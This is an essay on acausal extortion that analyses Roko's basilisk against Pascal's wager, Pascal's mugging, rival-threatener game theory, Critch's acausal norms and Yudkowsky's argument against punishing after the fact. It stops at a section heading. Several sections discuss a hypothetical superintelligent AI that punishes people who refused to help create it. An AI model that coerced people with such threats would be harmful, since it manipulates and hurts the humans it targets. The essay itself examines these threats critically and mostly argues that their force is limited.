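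The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Pascal seems to use it at one point to give God's existence a probability of one half, which Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a lottery ticket either wins or doesn't, but nobody should conclude that it has a half chance of winning. The result also depends on how we divide the possibilities. If the options are that a distant agent wants the dam or doesn't, each gets a half. If the options are that it wants a concrete dam, an earth dam or no dam, the probability that it wants a dam rises to two thirds (own illustration). Elga's principle about duplicates doesn't help, because it compares predicaments within one world, while A and B may exist in different possible worlds.

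Hilary Greaves defends a more careful use of indifference in *Cluelessness* (2016), a paper about the unforeseeable effects of people's actions. She distinguishes simple from complex cases. The day on which a couple conceives is a simple case. It may change who is alive centuries later, but for every story in which one day leads to a disaster, there is an equally good story in which another day does. James Lenman had doubted that indifference could justify setting such effects aside, but Greaves argues that using it here is much less problematic than he supposed. In a complex case, there are real considerations on both sides, and those on one side don't match those on the other.

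sisyphus's example of the ice cream looks like a simple case. For any alien that would punish somebody for choosing vanilla, there is a matching alien with the flavours swapped, and nothing the person knows makes either of them likelier. Some readers of Greaves doubt that choices are ever perfectly symmetrical. Even if somebody is only deciding which of two chairs to sit on, one may be closer or look a little older. But such a difference affects a threat only if it also indicates what distant agents want. Knowing that the vanilla is nearer the door tells nobody anything about aliens.

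The argument from symmetry works worst for the demand that made Roko's post famous, which is to help build an AI. An AI that wants to exist would have a reason to demand help, and its competitors would have a reason to punish the helpers. These are different kinds of agent with different histories, so swapping two labels doesn't turn one into the other. The argument works best for demands that few people would have worried about, such as choosing an ice cream.

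In complex cases, it may be better to use a range of probabilities than exact ones. Weatherson did this to represent Dr. Evil's uncertainty about who he was, and Brown could do the same for his uncertainty about A and B. Suppose he can say only that *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> differ by at most 1 in a billion. If both penalties are a trillion, the leverage could be anything from 1,000 in favour of the dam to 1,000 against it.

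Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies what he calls the maximality rule to decisions of this kind. The rule permits an option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. It permits Brown to vote either way.

If the threats were exactly equal, Brown's preference of 5 would settle the question, and he ought to vote against the dam. With the range instead of a tie, his preference only shifts the limits to 995 in favour of voting for the dam and 1,005 in favour of voting against it. Neither vote is better throughout the range, so he may follow his preference or obey A (own illustration). Duncan reaches a similar conclusion about the wager, since he thinks that people cannot compare the two gods' probabilities, not that the probabilities are equal.

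This doesn't prove that a target should ignore the threat, but it hardly helps the extorter either. A threat has to give people a reason to change what they do. If it makes obeying permissible but leaves refusing permissible too, Brown has no more reason to obey than he had before. If targets carry on as they would have done, the threat isn't worth making.

### Pascal's defenders and the extorter

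Pascal's defenders have tried to stop rival gods from spoiling the wager, and an extorter could try to borrow their arguments.

Some defenders of Pascal's wager, following William James, count only "genuine options". Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". George Schlesinger similarly took Pascal to be addressing readers who already know what genuine religion is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has clearly defined a genuine option, and that finding a god bizarre is hard to distinguish from being prejudiced against it. It also seems irrational to exclude a possibility merely for being unlikely when the stakes are this high, especially since the wager itself asks people to take an unlikely possibility seriously.

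Even if the restriction is acceptable for gods, it would do an extorter more harm than good. No tradition supports a particular distant agent, so a target who excludes B as a philosopher's invention has to exclude A for the same reason. Roko's AI isn't an exception just because it has been well known for more than a decade, since its fame comes from a blog post and the reaction to it, and neither is evidence about which agents exist.

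Schlesinger also proposed a tie-breaking rule, and Jordan proposed a similar one. If several options have infinite expected value, a person should choose the one most likely to deliver the infinite reward. The rule correctly prefers SAFE BET to LONG SHOT. It also means that the mere possibility of a rival god no longer defeats the wager, and the mere possibility of a rival extorter would no longer cancel a threat.

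Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give a more detailed method. They assume that nobody can experience infinite happiness at one moment, so an infinite reward must consist of finite happiness that lasts forever. They calculate the expected value of each choice over longer and longer periods and see what the ratio between those values approaches.

In their example, a man called Peter is choosing between eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a credence of 0.5, and it has the highest expected value over the first hundred years. Over 10,000 years, a view loosely based on Plato ties for first place with a version of Buddhism in which the afterlife lasts 100 trillion years. Over an unlimited period, the views with only finite rewards and punishments drop out of consideration and Islam comes first. Peter gives Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism a credence of only 0.03 each, but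 in the example Islam's punishment is twice as severe as that of the other two.

So the most likely option doesn't always win, because Peter has to consider both probability and severity, as Brown does when he compares *p*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>A</sub> with *p*<sub>B</sub>*L*<sub>B</sub>. An extorter could try to overcome a likelier rival by threatening something worse. The rival could do the same, but a worse threat would help either extorter only if Brown didn't find it proportionately less believable.

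Jackson and Rogers also consider the objection that there are infinitely many possible worldviews. They reply that every decision involves infinitely many ways the world could be, and that people always have to ignore most of them. That is true, but this is usually harmless because the ignored possibilities would barely affect the result. With a trillion-unit penalty, however, ignoring an agent whose probability is one in a billion changes the expected loss by 1,000 units (own illustration).

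The method works for Peter because the example supplies his credences. Brown can use it to combine probabilities he already has, but he has none for A and B that he could defend to three decimal places. An extorter who adopts the method can answer the objection that any conceivable rival cancels its threat, but it still has to show that its own product is larger than the rival's.

Paul Bartha's proposal, which Graham Oppy examines in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, is the most helpful reply for an extorter. Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. After each one, the person raises the probability of the gods who looked worth betting on and lowers that of the others. A jealous god, who rewards only its own followers, displaces a very nice god, who rewards everyone, because a bet on the jealous god is rewarded whichever of them exists.

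If two jealous gods compete, this rule squares the odds between them at every step. Suppose Brown starts with odds of 1.001 to 1 in favour of A over B. After thirteen steps, the odds would be about 3,600 to 1 (own illustration, assuming equal penalties and no other agents). He would become nearly certain of A without learning anything new about either agent. Oppy doubts that a person's interests alone can ever be a good enough reason to revise their beliefs. That doubt seems right, especially for threats, where Brown would become more confident that A exists because it would be bad for him if A did.

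An extorter can't avoid these comparisons by threatening an infinite punishment, because infinite values make it impossible to distinguish between acts that ought to be distinguished. Antony Duff showed that on the assumptions of Pascal's wager, brushing one's teeth and not brushing them both have infinite expected value, because either way one has some chance of going to heaven. Similarly, if Brown would face even a slight risk of infinite punishment after obeying A, for example because B exists, his expected loss is infinite whatever he does, and A's threat gives him no reason to obey.

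### Pascal's mugging

The wager also has a version with finite stakes. In the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people, a number far too large to write out in digits. The problem, as LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* explains, is that the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Adding a few more symbols to the number makes the threat immensely worse, and it is hard to believe that this makes it less likely by the same factor.

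*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises a reward in return. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger would keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 days against the one he gives up, and he hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that the change from threat to offer matters. A person who had firmly resolved to ignore all blackmail could dismiss Yudkowsky's stranger, but the resolution wouldn't cover Bostrom's mugger.

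Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal says that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than one of 100. Peter Baumann (not the Baumann who wrote about Alice and her button) notes in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If Pascal's confidence in the promise falls fast enough as the sum grows, the mugger cannot make the offer attractive by promising more.

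*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) tests this defence by continuing the conversation. Pascal decides that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is less than one in *x* million, so the expected value of any promise, however large, is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for a promise of *x* days, 2<sup>*x*</sup> colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal can bring it back down by choosing a formula that makes the chance fall faster as *x* grows, but he has to admit that he chose it only to keep his wallet.

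Hiller and Hasan's solution is that there are "many muggers", as there are many gods. Pascal can discount the mugger's tiny chance of a great reward if refusing also carries many equally tiny chances of great rewards that he hadn't considered. Some other being, for example, might reward him for keeping his wallet.

The "many muggers" solution suits acausal extortion better than Pascal's mugging, the case it was designed for, as long as the agents Brown has overlooked really are symmetrical with those he has in mind. Pascal's mugger is standing in front of him, and the other beings aren't. Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least slightly in favour of his claim, and with stakes this high a slight difference would be enough. A distant agent can't say the same, because it has never spoken to its target. Brown has heard nothing from either A or B, and if he is thinking about A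 because he read about it on a website, he has learned something about the website's users, not about A.

The worried user in the 2026 LessWrong debate denied that Roko's basilisk was a case of Pascal's mugging, because nobody expects to meet a magician from another dimension, but many people expect a superintelligent AI. The user thought the probability of a terrible outcome was not negligible, and that obeying the basilisk was more likely to reduce it than to increase it. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* supports part of this argument. It says that the name applies only if the stakes are very high and the probabilities very small, and that people sometimes misapply it to high-stakes cases regardless of their probability.

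If the user is right about the probability of a superintelligent AI, a target can't dismiss the basilisk just by ignoring all tiny probabilities. But a superintelligent AI could exist without punishing Brown for refusing a particular demand, and a higher probability that one will exist also makes the basilisk's rivals more likely. Let *s* be the probability that a superintelligent AI will exist. Given that one does, let *a* be the probability that it makes the basilisk's threat and *b* the probability that it makes the opposite threat. If both threats carry the penalty *L*, the leverage is *s*(*a* − *b*)*L*. Raising *s* from one in a million to one half multiplies the leverage from any existing imbalance by 500,000, but if *a* and *b* are equal, the leverage remains zero (own illustration). The user's main argument is about *s*, while the disagreement is about *a* and *b*.

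A similar exchange followed *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong question that proposed the many-gods objection as an answer to acausal blackmail. A commenter replied that future AIs are not "pulled randomly out of mindspace". People will build them in particular ways, and anyone arguing about what they would demand has to estimate how likely each kind is. This is a good reason not to assume that *a* equals *b*, but it is equally a reason not to assume that *a* is greater. Nobody in the exchange gave the probabilities needed to support either assumption.

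### Dividing effort among the agents

sisyphus had another answer to the idea that rival agents make acausal deals pointless. An agent doesn't have to choose a single partner, because it can divide its resources among several. The idea comes from the article on acausal trade by LessWrong, which suggests that an agent could do favours for many possible partners and weight its effort by the probability that each one exists.

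This makes sense for trade. If one possible partner wants trees planted and another wants music composed, somebody can do some of both. Opposite demands are different because the efforts undo each other. Suppose Brown has 100 to spend on the dam campaigns, and the expected loss is 300 from A's threat and 200 from B's. If he divides the money in proportion, he gives 60 to the campaign for the dam and 40 to the campaign against it, so he spends 100 to put one side ahead by 20.

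Brown may not even have protected himself as well as he could. If each agent reduces its punishment in proportion to what he gives its side, dividing the money removes 180 of A's expected loss and 80 of B's, or 260 in total. Giving everything to A's side would remove 300. Dividing the money in proportion to the expected losses is best only if the agents respond in a particular way, for example if every doubling of a contribution reduces the punishment by the same amount (own illustration, ignoring the cost of the contribution). Brown would therefore have to know how the agents respond to contributions as well as what they want.

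According to the article, an agent may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing, but the favours given and received should balance well enough in the limit of increasing superintelligence. That is little use to a person. If Brown can say only that the odds between A and B lie between 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, the rule gives a range of 40 to 60 percent of his money for the dam campaign, so he can't even tell which side to favour.

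## When every choice is punished

Even if opposite demands cancel exactly, the agents who make them may still carry out their punishments. In an example from sisyphus, one alien wants a person to order chocolate ice cream, another wants the person to order vanilla, and each punishes people who choose the wrong flavour. sisyphus accepted that the person can then order whatever they like, but only because somebody will punish them either way.

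Suppose Brown is at a counter that sells only vanilla and chocolate, and he prefers vanilla by 1. One alien would punish him for ordering vanilla, the other for ordering chocolate. He thinks each has a 0.001 probability of existing and punishing him, in which case he would lose 10,000. His exposure is 10 for either flavour, so the leverage is zero and he orders vanilla. With only the alien that punishes vanilla, he would order chocolate and lose 1. Adding the other alien lets him order the flavour he prefers, but raises his expected loss from 1 to 10 (own illustration).

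sisyphus was therefore right that the many-gods reply doesn't make anybody safe, and that adding rivals can make a target worse off. Cancellation settles what Brown should do, which is to order the flavour he likes. It leaves open how badly off he is. An exposure that he cannot change gives him no reason to act differently, just as the risk of an undetectable meteor gives him no reason to prefer chocolate. He may still want to know how large it is.

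### Demands and prohibitions

Suppose the counter also sells strawberry. If one alien punishes people for ordering vanilla and the other punishes them for ordering chocolate, Brown can avoid both punishments by ordering strawberry. But if one alien demands chocolate, the other demands vanilla, and each punishes any other order, strawberry is the worst choice because both will punish him for it. Demanding chocolate is equivalent to forbidding vanilla only when those are the only two flavours.

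The difference grows with the number of options. Suppose Brown has ten options and there is a probability of 0.01 that some agent is threatening him over this choice. He would lose 1,000 if punished, and the threat is equally likely to concern any of the ten. If the agent demands one option, it punishes the other nine, so every option has an exposure of 9. If it forbids one option, it punishes only that one, and every option has an exposure of 1 (own illustration). In both cases the leverage is zero, because all ten options are equally risky.

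With *n* options, a total threat probability of *P* and a penalty of *L*, the exposure is *PL*(*n* − 1)/*n* for demands and *PL*/*n* for prohibitions. If *PL* is 10, both formulas give 5 with two options. With a million options, the exposure is almost 10 for demands and 0.00001 for prohibitions. People usually have far more than ten options, so sisyphus's fear of being punished whatever one does is much more serious if distant agents make demands than if they issue prohibitions.

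Prohibitions take less effort to enforce than demands. If a target ignores the threat and picks one of the ten options at random, an agent that demands one of them has to punish the target nine times out of ten, while an agent that forbids one has to do so one time in ten. But an agent that needs Brown to order chocolate can't ensure that by forbidding only vanilla, because Brown could still order one of the other eight flavours. Which kind of threat is more common would depend on what distant agents want, and nobody knows that.

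### Whether rivals would threaten at all

These calculations assume the threats exist, but each alien has to decide whether to make one. The commenter who argued with sisyphus asked whether such a being would bother to copy people who have realised that it has many rivals with different values. If a copy lost interest in the being for that reason, the commenter also asked, would the being let it go or punish it for heresy?

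Suppose each alien gains 10 if Brown orders its flavour and loses 4 if it punishes him. Brown has no preference and tosses a coin unless a threat gives him a reason to choose. He also predicts correctly which aliens will threaten him, and they always follow through. If neither threatens, each expects to gain 5. If only one does, Brown obeys it, so it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If both do, the threats cancel and he tosses his coin. Each alien then gets its flavour half the time and has to punish him the other half, so it expects to gain 5 − 2 = 3 (own illustration). The table shows an alien's expected gain from each choice.

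| | The other alien refrains | The other alien threatens |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 5 | 0 |
| It threatens | 10 | 3 |

Each alien does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so two aliens that reason causally will both threaten and get 3 each, although both would have preferred 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Roko's argument began with. The outcome is worst for Brown, because one of the aliens is certain to punish him.

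In this game, each alien has a reason to keep its threat even though the threats cancel out. Each threat prevents Brown from obeying the other alien, and an alien that withdrew its threat would go from 3 to nothing. This defeats the argument, which sisyphus read the commenter as making, that the aliens would drop cancelled threats because they are pointless.

If an alien would lose more by punishing than it stands to gain, it would rather give way if it knew that the other was going to threaten. With a loss of 14 from punishing, for example, two aliens that both threaten end up losing 2 each on average. They cannot settle which of them gives way. If they are alike, the only stable arrangement is for each to threaten with a probability of 10/14, or about 71 percent. Both then threaten about 51 percent of the time, and Brown is in danger only in those cases (own illustration).

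All this assumes that Brown responds to threats. Suppose instead that he tosses his coin regardless, and that the cost is 4 again. An alien that threatens him gets 3, and one that refrains gets 5, whatever the other alien does. Threatening only loses money, so neither alien does it and Brown is safe.

Brown might also respond only some of the time. A lone threat is worth making if the probability that he responds is above 4/14, or about 29 percent. Answering a rival's threat with another is worthwhile if that probability is above 40 percent (own illustration). The opponent in the 2026 LessWrong debate made a similar point by comparing obedience to danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders. Giving in to the agents most inclined to extort people gives other agents a reason to start. Whether a person can become unresponsive is a question about refusing threats as a general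 policy.

Brown may be unresponsive to changes in the aliens' policies without having decided to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, he notices when an alien withdraws its threat, and he changes his order. A real target can't observe either alien's policy and has to estimate it from general considerations. If one alien withdrew its threat, Brown's estimate and his order would stay the same, and the alien would save the resources it would have used to punish him. The dilemma arises only if he can predict each alien well enough to notice when it withdraws its threat.

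Adding more rivals also weakens each one's reason to threaten. Suppose a million other aliens have already made threats, each picking a side by tossing a coin, and Brown somehow counts them all and obeys the larger side. One more threat affects his order only if the million are exactly tied, which has a probability of about 0.0008. An alien that made that threat would gain about 0.004 on average and lose about 2 on punishments. To break even, it would have to value his obedience roughly 1,250 times as much as not having to carry out one punishment (own illustration, assuming equal penalties). Some agents might care that much, but sisyphus's picture of countless aliens punishing people over every possible choice requires most of them to spend resources on threats that have almost no chance of changing anyone's choice.

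### Rival principals in economics

Economists study similar situations, called common agency, in which several "principals" try to influence one "agent", such as an employee or a voter. According to *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (2026), Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1985 that when nobody minds risk, principals who compete to hire the same agent may in effect collude, even if they do not communicate. This suggests that coordination doesn't always require messages. But unlike the agents in these models, who can read a contract and turn it down, Brown can't read the aliens' terms or decline to deal with them.

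*Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don't* (Dutta, Levine and Modica, 2018) comes closer to the ice cream case because its principals can punish as well as reward. One example is a Catholic Democrat who values belonging to both church and party, which want opposite votes on abortion. In the model, each group commits to how severely it will punish. The voter sees both commitments and then votes or stays home. Each group gets only an imperfect signal of what the voter did, so it sometimes punishes a voter who obeyed.

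A group's threat can get the voter to turn out only if it is severe enough to meet the earlier condition for Brown to comply. In this case *p* is 1, because the voter knows that the group exists.

If neither group is willing to threaten anything that severe, neither makes a threat and the voter stays at home. If only one group is willing, it threatens just enough to get its way. If both are willing, the model has a single equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In this equilibrium, the groups choose the severity of their threats at random, within limits, and the voter obeys the more severe threat. The weaker group sometimes makes no threat, and on average it gains nothing.

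Suppose the voter's obedience is worth 10 to the stronger group and 6 to the weaker, and both have ample resources. On average, the stronger group nets 4 and the weaker nets zero. Before subtracting what they spend on punishing the voter, their combined average gain is between 6 and 10, depending on how often each wins, so they must spend between 2 and 6. If each unit spent inflicts a loss of 1,000, the voter's expected punishment is between 2,000 and 6,000 (own illustration, using the model's equilibrium).

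As the groups become more evenly matched, they compete more aggressively and the stronger group keeps less. The two aliens in the prisoner's dilemma kept 3 each only because the severity of each punishment and the resources spent on it were fixed. If they could outbid each other, as the groups can, two equally matched aliens would spend everything they gained.

For the voter, the result depends on how easily the groups can cause harm. If the weaker group can do nothing worse than withdraw the benefits of membership, people still join both. If the groups can punish severely with little effort, their rivalry does so much damage that nobody gains from belonging to both. Dutta and colleagues suggest that this is why violent gangs should have few members in common. A distant agent that could run copies of people using almost no resources would be an extreme case of easy punishment. Unlike people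 who choose to join these groups, Brown never chose to join anything.

The model therefore implies that a target does badly when they face two capable rivals and respond to whichever threatens more. It gives no reason to think Brown is such a target. In the model, the voter sees both threats before deciding, and each group tries to make the larger threat because it knows this.

A double agent is in a similar position to Brown. In *Le Bureau des Légendes*, Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026) model a spy coerced by rival intelligence services, which they call "antagonistic common agency". They find that how long the arrangement lasts falls exponentially with the number of rival agencies. In their model, the arrangement breaks down because an agency learns about the spy from his effort and from traceable leaks. Distant agents can't investigate each other's dealings with Brown in that way, so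 the finding doesn't carry over directly.

### How rivals might agree to refrain

In the ice cream game, both aliens would gain if neither threatened Brown. They can't sign a treaty, but if they follow a logical decision theory and reason alike, each may take its own restraint as settling what the other does. Suppose the other alien makes the same choice with probability *q*. Refraining is then worth 5*q* and threatening is worth 3*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so refraining is better if *q* is above about 0.83 (own illustration). The aliens' choices must be more likely to match than those of the two players in the opening example, where a probability of 0.625 was enough.

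Andrew Critch expects distant civilisations to converge on shared norms, and his post *acausal normalcy* describes how they might. Many stories about acausal trade have two civilisations simulate each other, each simulation containing another. Critch thinks writing out arguments about each other would be much more efficient, because an argument can refer to itself without going on forever. He points to Payor's Lemma, a result in logic.

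To see how it works, let *x* be the statement that both aliens refrain, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose the aliens' rules ensure that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. In words, they will both refrain if it is provable that a proof of their restraint would guarantee their restraint. This sounds circular, but *x* follows in six steps:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true of any statement.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), from step 1, because whatever provably follows from something provable is itself provable.
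3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the condition on the aliens' rules.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because step 4 has just been proved.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

Each alien must have a rule of the right kind, and somebody must be able to prove that the two rules together meet the condition. Neither has to simulate the other, but this is still a lot to expect of two agents that have never been in contact.

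Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are especially likely to be widespread. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation would need another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself or its ideas. Extorting Brown into reshaping his own world would presumably violate such a norm. Critch also suggests that civilisations could promote some norms by refusing certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes.

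The opponent in the 2026 debate expected a general norm against extortion because extortion tends to leave everyone with less than they could have had. For example, the two aliens end up with 3 each instead of 5.

The worried user's April post considers a more forceful deterrent. An AI that cared about evolved life might attack one that tortured people. If the torturer expected to lose a millionth of its territory to such attacks, its threats would have to increase its share of possible worlds by at least as much to be worthwhile. The user thought the threats very plausibly could do so, and that the two AIs might be too far apart ever to meet. Because this deterrent depends on a physical attack, it would not work against an agent that nobody can reach.

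### When rivals want the same thing

Coordination can also make matters worse for the target. The April post questions the idea that rival demands leave people free to ignore them all, since competing agents could also cooperate. Payor's Lemma doesn't favour restraint either, because *x* can be any statement. If *x* says that both aliens will punish anyone who refuses to build a telescope, and their rules meet the same condition, the lemma implies that they will.

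Two aliens that want opposite things have little to gain from making a common demand about them. Brown's order is worth 10 to one alien or the other, so they can never get more than 10 in total, and they already get that if neither threatens. They would need to demand something else that both want. Suppose agents A and B each threaten Brown with a leverage of 9 and make opposite demands about the dam. The threats cancel. If both instead used their threats to demand a telescope, the combined leverage would be 18, and Brown would have a reason to build one if he would lose less than 18 by doing so (own illustration). He would still have to work out that they had settled on a telescope.

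Dutta and colleagues show that rival principals can sometimes steer an agent towards a compromise without any agreement between them. Their model includes a compromise that both principals prefer to losing. For instance, each side in a civil war may prefer that somebody stay neutral rather than join the enemy. The outcome depends mostly on how the compromise looks to the principals. Suppose that obeying a principal triggers its punishment 10 percent of the time and siding with its rival does so 90 percent of the time. If compromising triggers each principal's punishment more than half the time, the agent never compromises, however valuable that would be. Below half, the agent sometimes compromises. If the compromise is also worth more to the two principals together than outright victory is to either, it becomes almost certain as they get better at recognising it (own illustration of the model's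 condition, assuming that all the actions are equally burdensome for the agent).

A compromise of this kind would stop the rivals' threats from cancelling out, since both would be pushing the target in the same direction. It would also make the target safer, because the principals are less likely to punish people who compromise than people who side with the enemy. For distant agents, the compromise must be an act that both agents and the target can recognise as one. Nobody in the debate has suggested a plausible candidate.

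### Whether the norms would cover people

The April post raises another objection to relying on norms. Distant minds may well agree not to exploit one another, but their agreement might cover only those who can take part in the reasoning fluently, which people probably can't. The post compares this with how people treat other animals. People often accept that animals can suffer but still leave them out of moral bargains because animals can't argue for a place. A superintelligence might leave people out for the same reason.

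The post includes two replies. The first is that a norm against harming anybody is simpler than one that exempts some victims, so it might be more widespread. The user answers that simplicity can't be the only thing that matters, or every mind in the multiverse would be stuck on elementary logic. The second is that a superintelligence could never be sure it wasn't on the wrong side of a higher line drawn by far more advanced minds. The user is unsure whether this would worry a superintelligence enough to make it cautious.

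A commenter on Critch's post raised a related doubt, that the more powerful a being is, the less it gains from cooperating with the weak. Uncertainty about its own rank might make it more careful, but the commenter saw no reason to expect this caution to exactly offset the difference in power.

The objection works well against anyone who expects the norms to protect people for their own sake. It works less well against the aliens' reason for restraint in the ice cream game, which is that threats against Brown leave both aliens worse off. Similarly, if two fishing fleets agree to limit their catch, more fish survive even though the fish aren't parties to the agreement.

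But the fleets might instead divide up the sea, and the aliens could likewise divide their targets, so that each threatened only its own half and faced no competition there. If everyone obeyed, this would be worth 5 to each alien on average, the same as refraining. If some people refused, punishing them would leave the aliens with less, and refraining would be better as long as the targets split evenly when left alone. If refusals were rare enough, the aliens would have almost no reason to prefer restraint. Brown would then face only one threatener, and no rival threat would cancel its leverage.

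Critch doesn't claim that norms would prevent every abuse. He points out that people treat each other badly despite having norms, and he doubts that an AI would automatically discover and obey acausal ones. In *acausal norms are a lot less weird and more “normal” than acausal trades*, a discussion of his post, a reader thought that such norms could feasibly be figured out but weren't relevant at present, and Critch agreed. The possibility of such norms is a reason to expect threats to be less common among agents capable of making them, but nobody can say by how much.

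### Agents who would do no harm

sisyphus's conclusion that a person will suffer whatever they do counts only the agents who punish. A later commenter objected that the same reasoning has to include agents who reward people whatever they choose, and worlds with no such agents at all. Treating punishing, rewarding and absent gods as equally likely, the commenter put the chance of a good or neutral outcome at two thirds. The commenter then argued that the neutral case was likelier still, because a god of either kind would probably have left some evidence.

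The two-thirds figure relies on the principle of indifference, so it changes with how the possibilities are divided. The remark about evidence is also weaker for distant agents, which by definition can't leave any. Even so, if Brown has to take unseen punishers seriously because they are possible, he has to do the same for unseen benefactors.

A benefactor's effect on Brown depends on what it rewards. An alien that rewards people for ignoring threats adds to the leverage in favour of ignoring them. An alien that gives Brown a treat worth 10,000 whichever flavour he orders doesn't affect his choice, but if it has a 0.001 probability of existing, it offsets his exposure of 10 on average (own illustration). The worried user, though, thought severe suffering was so much worse than happiness is good that no ordinary reward could make up for it. Somebody with that view should look only at the exposure.

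Harmless copies can reduce the exposure itself. Suppose Brown is convinced that he is a copy. If agents who punish copies make one for every 99 that others make for harmless purposes, he should think he has a 1 percent chance of being a copy made by the punishers (own illustration, using Elga's principle and assuming that all the copies are in the same world). The opponent in the 2026 debate expected the proportion to be favourable, because agents who like people have a reason to simulate them, while extorters would rather spend their resources on something else.

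That is a plausible guess about motives, and the ice cream game partly supports it, because an extorter needs obedience in return for every punishment it carries out. But we still can't get a number from it. Benevolent agents might also prefer to create new people instead of copying Brown, and an agent with no interest in him would make no copies, so it would not reduce the share of copies made by harmful agents.

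## Whether the threatener would carry out the punishment

Suppose Brown has refused Green's demand. Punishing him now would use Green's resources and gain her nothing. This was the main objection that readers of Roko's post raised, and it is still the simplest reply to any threat from a distant agent.

### Punishing after the fact

Extorters in ordinary life often have a reason to punish a victim who refuses, even when doing so costs them money. Baumann's Alice loses $500 if she presses her button after Bob has refused. But suppose she plans to threaten ten more people, who will hear what happened to Bob. Pressing the button is then worth the $500 if it raises each person's chance of paying her $1,000 by more than 5 percentage points (own illustration).

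A distant agent has no such audience. Brown will never learn what Green did to anybody else, and nobody else in his position will learn what she did to him, so she can't earn a reputation by punishing him or lose one by letting him off.

If Green follows causal decision theory and doesn't enjoy punishing people, this makes the probability of punishment *q* zero, as it would have for Roko's Bob, so her leverage is also zero. She would gain nothing by committing herself in advance, either. Alice could wire her button to go off automatically and show Bob the wiring. Green could build a similar machine, but she would conclude that it had no effect on Brown, because he would never see it. She would conclude the same about a copy of Brown that she is watching, because the copy hears nothing from her before it chooses.

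One participant in the 2026 LessWrong debate thought such an agent would have a reason to change its own decision theory so that it kept acausal bargains, but only bargains that begin after the change. It would expect future predictors to respond to the change, but it would not believe that it could affect predictions people had already made. The worried user answered that an AI might learn timeless decision theory before it became powerful, and would then have no reason to go back. The participant replied that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it. Whether an AI in Brown's future could have a reason to punish him may therefore depend on how it reasoned at the start.

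Under a logical decision theory, Green would instead judge her policy as a whole. If she gains more from compliance than she loses from punishments, she should follow the policy, even though each punishment alone is a pure loss. Yudkowsky points out that most arguments against mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly also arguments against the objection that punishment comes too late. Anyone who thinks two copies of an agent should cooperate in the dilemma therefore needs another reason to dismiss the threat.

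### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky offered such a reason in 2014, in a text that Raemon quotes at length. It has five steps:

1. A threatener does best if the target believes the threat and the threatener never spends anything on punishment.
2. It therefore has a reason to punish only if really punishing gets it more compliance than merely seeming ready to.
3. Really punishing gets it more compliance only if targets can tell a threatener that will punish from one that only seems to.
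4. Telling them apart takes very strong knowledge of the threatener, which no human has.
5. So the threatener has no reason to punish.

Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player would most like to defect while the other expects cooperation. Two AIs that knew each other well enough, and badly wanted to cooperate, might overcome the problem. He doubted that any human could, even one trying to be blackmailed, and saw no reason why anybody would try.

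The argument requires a change to the threatener's condition, *DG* > *K*[(1 − *s*)*q* + *sr*]. There, *D* was the increase in compliance compared with making no threat. But some of that increase comes from people's beliefs alone, and the threatener gets it without punishing anybody. Let *t* be the probability that a target expects punishment if the threatener really would punish, and *f* the probability that the target expects it if the threatener wouldn't. If expecting punishment makes a target more likely to comply by *h*, the increase that the threatener gets from really punishing is

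*D* = (*t* − *f*)*h*

In the earlier example, a tenth of targets would have complied anyway and the threat raised this to three tenths, so *h* is 0.2. If targets can always tell real threateners from bluffers, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0. The threatener then gains 10 per target and loses 6.3 by punishing, as before. If targets recognise every real threatener but fall for 40 percent of bluffs, the gain drops to 6, which is less than the loss, so punishing is no longer worthwhile. If *t* equals *f*, the gain is zero, because a bluffer gets as much compliance without punishing anyone (own illustration).

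Green can't do anything to seem dangerous, as an ordinary bluffer must, because Brown's beliefs about her come from what he has read and thought about on Earth. Unless his reasoning somehow reflects her decision, he will believe the same things whichever way she decides, and *t* will equal *f*.

Raemon adds that a human "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count" as modelling one, and guesses that modelling one would take at least a planet-sized brain. The claim about vague imagining is plausible. Yudkowsky also wrote that he knew of further obstacles but would not describe them in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit. Nobody else can weigh arguments he hasn't given, so readers can judge his case only on the five steps.

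The first step assumes that punishing leaves the threatener worse off. An agent that enjoyed punishing would have no reason to bluff, so the agent's wishes matter here too.

### How programs could know each other

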